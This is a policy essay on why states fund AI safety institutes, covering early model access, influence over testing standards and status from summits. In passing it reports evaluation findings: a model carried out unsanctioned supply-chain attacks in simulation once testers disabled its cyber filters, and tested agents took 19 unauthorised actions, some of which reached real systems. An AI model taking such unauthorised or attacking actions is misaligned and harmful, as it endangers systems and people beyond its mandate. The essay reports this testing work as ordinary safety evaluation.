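The American centre has had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In 2025, the centre and the British institute tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and reported faults for the company to fix.

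British testing is also voluntary, but the terms can include access that ordinary customers cannot buy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so they could see what the model would attempt without them.

Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion piece, attributes Britain's early access to the funding of its AI safety institute, which it puts at 16 times the Australian level. Funding may not be the only reason, because the Australian institute was still being set up. But total funding seems to matter more than funding as a share of GDP. Singapore's grant is large relative to its GDP, yet Singapore did not get Mythos Preview either. A developer wants testers who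 can find something useful and keep the model secure, and a grant's size relative to GDP doesn't help with either.

### Access through expertise and access through power

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives the American government another way to get access. It told national security agencies to build a secret benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies then had to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The government would preview qualifying models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

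The framework is formally voluntary. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department banned people who were not US nationals, whatever their skills, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The government lifted the ban less than three weeks later, but developers had seen what the government could do. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by July the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

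The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A British minister therefore could not know whether the institute had access under a rule, as a favour or because of an oversight.

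This difference matters because a private benefit encourages a government to contribute more only if contributing more increases the benefit. The United States can demand access because the developers are American companies, so access gives it little reason to fund its testing centre well. Britain has to earn access by running a good institute. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Britain's need to earn access could help explain why, even if access is worth more to the United States in total.

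A government that can demand a model still needs skilled people to test it, so access gives the United States some reason to hire testers.

### What a head start is worth

Without early testing, a country with no frontier developer would learn what a new model can do at the same time as everyone else, including criminals and hostile states. Early testing gives it time to warn hospitals, banks and power companies. The White House also appears to value this head start. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, with the stated aim of securing American systems first.

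Britain's own defences use the institute's results. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers had left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience.

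Testing also gives the institute's staff experience that a government could not buy from a consultant, including experience of how a test environment can fail. In late July, the institute ran 122 cyber tests of agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some of these actions reached real systems, although the institute found no resulting harm.

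Other countries share much of this value. The institute released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts elsewhere cited them widely. Other governments could act on the same warning without paying for a test. Britain keeps the advantage of seeing the findings first, the details it does not publish and the experience of its staff. Access itself is an exclusive benefit, but the knowledge it yields is only partly exclusive.

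Whether early access favours small states depends on how much it costs to earn. The protection it brings is probably worth more to a country with a larger economy, which has more to protect. The cost of a competent institute grows much less with the size of the economy, because testing a model takes the same skills in any country. In this invented example, access prevents cyber damage worth 0.01 percent of GDP each year, and an institute good enough to earn it costs £60 million a year.

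| GDP | Yearly value of access | What the state does | Spending per £1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 billion | £30 million | Goes without | £0 |
| £1 trillion | £100 million | Pays for an institute | £60 |
| £3 trillion | £300 million | Pays for an institute | £20 |
| £23 trillion, with power over developers | £2.3 billion | Demands access | £0 |

Mid-sized states contribute the most relative to their size, because the smallest state cannot justify the cost and the largest does not have to pay it. The Australian proposal in Pearls and Irritations, for example, calls for up to A$100 million a year to put Australia's institute alongside the British one. The full amount would be about A$36 per A$1 million of GDP, almost twice Britain's ratio.

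Britain's large budget fits this pattern, but Japan's smaller institute does not, since Japan has a slightly larger economy. Japan's planned expansion may be an attempt to catch up. Alternatively, Japanese ministers may have kept the institute small because they expected Britain to publish its findings and thought a second set of tests would add little.

A token institute is unlikely to persuade a developer to share unreleased models, so a government cannot gain access just by announcing one. Once developers trust an institute, however, doubling its staff may not get it access to many more models. The prospect of access therefore gives a government a strong reason to reach the necessary standard and a weaker reason to go beyond it.

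### When access stops

Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first major model that a developer kept from the British institute before launch. Anthropic gave access to comparable American organisations and did not publicly explain the decision. Three weeks later, on September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked the companies not to share these models with Britain until American authorities had tested them.

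A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier, the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both can be true if American officials had finished with that model first. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

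Britain's expertise had not changed during those weeks, so expertise was not enough to guarantee access. Any national AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious", according to Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank. McBride's reason is that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

The Treasury announced its additional £120 million for the institute in October, despite the interruption in access. If access were Britain's main reason for paying, losing it should have led to a smaller budget, so the announcement is weak evidence against that motive. It is weak because the interruption lasted about six weeks, and governments plan budgets over months. Ministers may also have expected that a stronger institute would be harder to shut out.

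A longer interruption would be a better test, and it might do lasting damage. Researchers who took a pay cut to study unreleased models would have less reason to stay, and as they left, developers would have less reason to resume sharing. The same feedback makes a new institute hard to start, because it has neither the staff nor the models to attract the other. Two similar countries could end up with very different institutes if one began a few years earlier.

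Britain could try to secure access by law instead of relying on trust. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. However, its smaller market gives it less leverage than the United States has, and a developer might delay its British launch. A legal right to test would also weaken Britain's private reason to run an excellent institute, because a mediocre one would have the same right.

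## Influence over standards and diplomatic standing

In April 2026, the American testing centre, then abbreviated CAISI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro partly with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software (CAISI, 2026). The White House could interrupt Britain's access to new models that September, but it could not take back software that Americans already used. A state that writes the tools and rules others adopt may keep that influence even when it loses early access. Hosting the meetings where countries discuss such rules may also bring it prestige.

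### What the author of a standard gains

A standard is one of several workable methods, chosen for everyone to use. The country whose method is chosen has little to change, while others have to retrain staff, rewrite software and repeat tests. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several countries to study who gains from international accounting and product standards. They found that a country's influence depended less on its economic power than on whether its standards bodies supplied information early and presented a single position. American companies were often at a disadvantage because many competing bodies represented them. The book does not cover AI, but it suggests that a small, well-organised state can influence rules that larger states will follow.

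A small state may also lose proportionally more from someone else's standard, because its companies usually sell a larger share of their output abroad. Suppose a large state's companies sell $1,000 billion of technology a year, 20 percent of it abroad, and a small state's companies sell $20 billion, 80 percent of it abroad. If an unfamiliar standard costs them 0.1 percent of foreign sales, the large state loses $200 million and the small one $16 million. Relative to total sales, the small state's loss is four times as large. If a drafting team that could prevent the loss costs $5 million in either country, both should pay for one, but the small state will spend 50 times as large a share of its companies' sales.

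Whoever chooses a test can also affect what people believe about a model. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make the Chinese model look weak. Still, the difference between two months and eight could affect a government's export policy or a company's choice of supplier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues more generally that controlling benchmarks gives power over how people understand AI's progress.

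### Who uses Inspect

When the British government released Inspect in May 2024, it promised "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Two years later, Inspect has had some clear influence. Apollo Research, a group that tests advanced models, dropped its own system after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new tests on it. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code. This evidence comes from UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, which presents the institute's own work in a good light.

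CAISI's report on DeepSeek is stronger evidence, because the American centre had no reason to advertise a British product. CAISI ran three of its nine tests with Inspect's built-in agent, which lets a model act, see the result and decide what to do next. But CAISI had written two of those three tests itself, so the Americans decided what to measure, although Britain influenced how they ran the tests.

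Since Inspect is free for anyone to use, Britain keeps little of the benefit to itself beyond a large say over the main version and a staff that knows it well. Users who have written many tests for Inspect would also find it hard to switch to another tool.

In 2026 the institute published a guide to the rest of its testing system, including how it contains untrusted code and manages computing power. It invites other organisations to use the guide as a model for building their own AISI. Sharing these methods helps other countries catch up, so it makes more sense if Britain wants others to adopt them, or simply wants more testing done, than if it mainly wants to be ahead.

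### Whose text the network adopted

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025. Narayan, the British AI minister, said that by bringing nations together "we'll lead from the front", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

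The Americans describe the network differently. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* (2026) says that CAISI founded it and hosted the December meeting. It adds that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests.

These claims can be checked against *Best Practice* (2026), the first agreed guidance from the network, which is now abbreviated NAAIMES. British influence is clearest in the advice on getting a model to perform at its best. A tester may rewrite the instructions many times to find out what a model can do. The model's score on the questions used for this may be too high, because the instructions suit those particular questions. The guidance recommends dividing the questions into three sets and refers readers to the British institute's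 protocol for details. With 100 questions, a tester might use 4 for a first look, 72 for improving the instructions and 24 for the final score.

The guidance also names Inspect four times as an example of suitable software, each time alongside Singapore's Moonshot. Britain coordinated the work and added to it, but the guidance builds mainly on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which it cites at least ten times. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026, six months before the network completed its guidance.

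This is some evidence against the idea that generous contributors get more influence. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, although it can draw on the experience of NIST, the much larger standards agency that houses it. Producing an early draft through the right institution may give a country more influence over standards than years of spending.

Smaller members have had the most opportunity for influence on questions the network has not settled. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers that followed the guidance. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada about which findings testers should publish, and France about what to prioritise when money and staff are short. If later guidance adopts their answers, these countries will have gained influence by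 contributing a few experts' time.

### Singapore's route to an international standard

Singapore started earlier than Britain. In May 2022 it announced AI Verify, a voluntary framework and set of software tools that companies can use to check their AI systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and security. AI Verify does not give systems a pass or fail result, and its first version was not designed for generative AI.

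In October 2023, Singapore and NIST published a "crosswalk", a document showing which parts of AI Verify meet which parts of the American framework for managing AI risks. One of AI Verify's accountability checks, for example, counts towards two American categories. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk* notes that a company that has done the check in Singapore can save money by reusing it in the United States. NIST (2025) published a second crosswalk covering generative AI.

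The crosswalks show that the two frameworks are compatible, but not that Singapore changed American policy. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also lists mappings to an OECD recommendation on AI, the proposed EU AI Act and other texts. An American company selling in Singapore can use the same document, so the saving is not limited to Singapore's companies.

Joint testing has given Singapore a more active role. Its institute led an exercise in which network members tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work elsewhere. In February 2026 the network agreed that tests should take different languages and cultures into account, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore probably helped put the subject on the agenda, although Japan, Kenya and others had their own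 reasons to raise it. The July 2026 guidance contains little practical advice on the subject.

Singapore's most ambitious attempt to influence standards is a proposed international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. EnterpriseSG and IMDA, the government agency behind AI Verify, say in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that it draws on AI Verify and on Singapore's guide to testing applications. They call it the first international standard of its kind, but ISO, the international standards organisation, lists it as a technical specification under development. A working group has prepared a draft, which other countries can still rewrite or let lapse.

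Singapore has been open about wanting this kind of influence. According to the AI Verify Foundation, one press release was headed "Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI standards". If the draft becomes a standard with Singapore's methods largely intact, Singapore will have achieved that aim in at least one case.

### Business for testing firms

In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit companies that test AI systems. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, reports that the companies pay no fee and that accreditation gives them a chance to meet customers. The programme builds on an earlier scheme that pairs companies using AI with independent testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, states that one aim of the earlier scheme is to help a viable market for AI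 assurance grow, so the private benefit is deliberate.

The income is also small so far. The scheme tested 30 applications in its first 15 months. If each test earned the tester S$100,000, which is only a guess, the total would be S$3 million, while the grant to the Digital Trust Centre averages S$12.5 million over the same length of time. Some of the income may leave Singapore, because the companies interested in accreditation include PwC, a multinational.

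The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes tests of applications including a hiring assistant, a clinical chatbot for junior doctors and a customer service bot. Such tests can prevent harm, but a state that contributes in order to build a testing industry will tend to develop methods for ensuring the everyday reliability that customers pay for rather than for preventing catastrophes.

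The plainest statement of this commercial motive is an article in Pearls and Irritations that proposes up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute and presents the money as a business investment. The article argues that testing and compliance work tends to concentrate in countries with strong institutions, and that Australia can either help shape global standards now or adapt to them later. It adds that the opportunity will not last, because reputations form early.

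The article cites an estimate that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. The proposed spending would pay for itself if the institute increased that gain by about 0.09 percent. But the article does not estimate how much of the gain depends on the institute, or how much testing business Australia could win. At a 20 percent profit margin, companies would need A$500 million in extra yearly sales to earn A$100 million in profit. The opportunity would shrink if Canada, Japan and South Korea all followed the same advice.

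### What large markets can still decide

A standard is worth more if companies have to follow it to sell their products. The European Union can make a test a condition of selling to its 450 million people, and companies may then use the same test everywhere to avoid keeping two versions. According to the network's guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires tests to be reproducible and valid outside the laboratory. Singapore cannot use its own market to exert that kind of pressure.

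Large states also hold useful positions inside standards bodies. A draft from ISO (2025) lists the American standards institute, ANSI, as secretariat. The secretariat organises the work, which helps American experts learn early what is coming, but it is supposed to be neutral, so the role does not give the United States control over the result.

Formal voting favours small states because each participating country has one vote in an ISO committee. More than 35 national bodies were due to attend the committee's meeting in Singapore in April 2026. One vote in 35 is about 3 percent, while Singapore produces about 0.5 percent of world GDP and the United States about 26 percent. But a vote costs little to keep, so it gives a government no reason to fund serious safety work.

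Influence through drafting standards is a better reward for effort, because other countries will seldom adopt a testing method unless the state that wrote it has tried it and can answer technical questions. That state benefits most from already knowing the method, though countries with similar practices gain too. A small trading economy can gain more relative to its size. Drafting therefore meets the three tests for a private benefit reasonably well, as long as larger markets don't impose a different method. Its weakness is that states will prefer to standardise whatever their companies sell.

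### Standing as a recognised rank

A state's status is the rank others recognise it as having. Status is scarce because a state can move up only if another moves down. If every government doubled its spending on AI safety, the world might be safer, but the most generous government would have no more status than before. A place in a group such as the network of institutes is less scarce, though membership distinguishes a state less as more countries join.

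A simple contest shows how this scarcity affects effort. Suppose that recognition as the leading small state in AI safety is worth £50 million to whichever state wins it, and that each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of what they all spend. In the standard solution, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, each of *n* contestants spends

£50 million × (*n* − 1)/*n*².

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together |
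|---|---|---|
| 2 | £12.5 million | £25 million |
| 5 | £8 million | £40 million |
| 10 | £4.5 million | £45 million |

As more states compete for influence and standing, each spends less but total spending rises. The prize is worth the same to every state, so the smallest spends the largest share of its income. Only one state wins, but everyone can benefit if the competitors spend the money on testing rather than on receptions and publicity, which benefit almost nobody.

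Research on Norway supports the idea that small states want status. *Small State Status Seeking* (2015), edited by Benjamin de Carvalho and Iver Neumann, describes how Norway has sought recognition through peace mediation, foreign aid and support for allied military operations. A small state cannot gain rank through military strength, so it tries to be useful to great powers and to earn a reputation as a good member of international society. The evidence comes from case studies, in which a wish for status is hard to separate from conviction.

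Status rewards real work when credit depends on results, as it did in Norway's best-known diplomatic success. Norway helped Israelis and Palestinians hold talks in 1993, but because the talks were secret, it could win public credit only after they reached an agreement. The host of an AI summit gets attention during the event, whether or not it leads to anything.

### What summit hosts did next

Four countries have hosted the main series of AI summits since 2023, and all of them have set up a safety institute.

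| Host | Summit | The host's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Launched at the summit, with £66 million in 2025/26 |
| South Korea | May 2024 | Opened six months later, short of staff at first |
| France | February 2025 | Announced shortly before the summit, bringing together existing bodies |
| India | February 2026 | Announced a year before the summit |

The dates suggest that a summit gives a government a deadline for having something to show, but they do not prove that hosting caused the spending. Britain had already created a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023, before the summit. Britain's budget since then is good evidence of a lasting contribution, but comparable budgets are missing for France and India.

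Singapore held its first conference on AI safety research in April 2025, two months after a summit in Paris that had put more emphasis on adoption and investment. Larger states were paying less attention to safety, so Singapore had fewer competitors for the credit. Max Tegmark of MIT said the Paris summit had left the false impression that people disagreed about AI safety, and called Singapore's government "clever" to show otherwise, according to Euronews (2025).

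Two IMDA officials were also among the five writing coordinators of *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed. This gave them influence over the text, but influence over research is harder to find, because no funder appears to have said that it moved money as a result. The document also drew on existing lists of priorities from the British institute, NIST, Anthropic and others, so a laboratory that follows it may be doing what it already planned.

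Singapore hosted a second conference in May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Three of the 14 members of the document's steering committee were from Singapore. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo 2026), Singapore's digital minister called hosting "an honour for us". Hosts usually say such things, but the government's decision to pay for a second meeting suggests that it valued the first.

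### Credit for signatures

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 is an extreme case of signatories gaining recognition for little commitment. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement as too weak.

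The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But signing it does not oblige anyone to spend more on managing them.

The list of signers is a poor guide to who does most. Mistral signed although it came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index, while Google, whose AI laboratory came third, did not. Similarly, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, although Britain had the best-funded institute relative to GDP in the comparison of five countries.

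It is too early to know whether the signers of the Paris Call will do more, but an earlier promise suggests that a deadline would have helped. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before it opened. The deadline also let outsiders see who had kept the promise. Without one, a company that has done nothing can always say that it is still working on it.

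France had to organise the meeting. President Emmanuel Macron said that around 50 people took part in Paris and online, including heads of government and leaders of major laboratories, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. If the meeting leads to faster warnings about dangerous incidents, the world will benefit considerably for the expense of one conference. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which could give countries another chance to make the promises specific.

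### When safety loses favour

A state gains status only from things that others admire, and what others admire can change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. In December, the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the network's priorities.

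New names alone are weak evidence, since an institute can do the same work under another title. The British institute kept its budget of around £60 million a year and continued to test for dangerous abilities. The network's guidance is stronger evidence because it leaves out some of the tests most relevant to severe misuse and loss of control: attempts to break safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, and leaves most questions about AI agents to other documents.

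The guidance is for new testers, automated tests are a sensible place to start, and the network plans to work on agents next. These reasons could explain the choice of subject, but the subject also suits ten governments with different views, because few would object to advice on keeping good records. A coordinator that wants credit for an agreement has a reason to choose subjects on which governments can easily agree.

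Status goes only to states that others single out, and a small state probably values a rise in rank more, relative to its size, than the United States does. Status does less well on the remaining test, because recognition often comes from announcements and signatures that require little. Outsiders could change this by publishing each year what every host and signer had spent, tested and shared since the last meeting. Governments would then have to do some of the work to get the credit.
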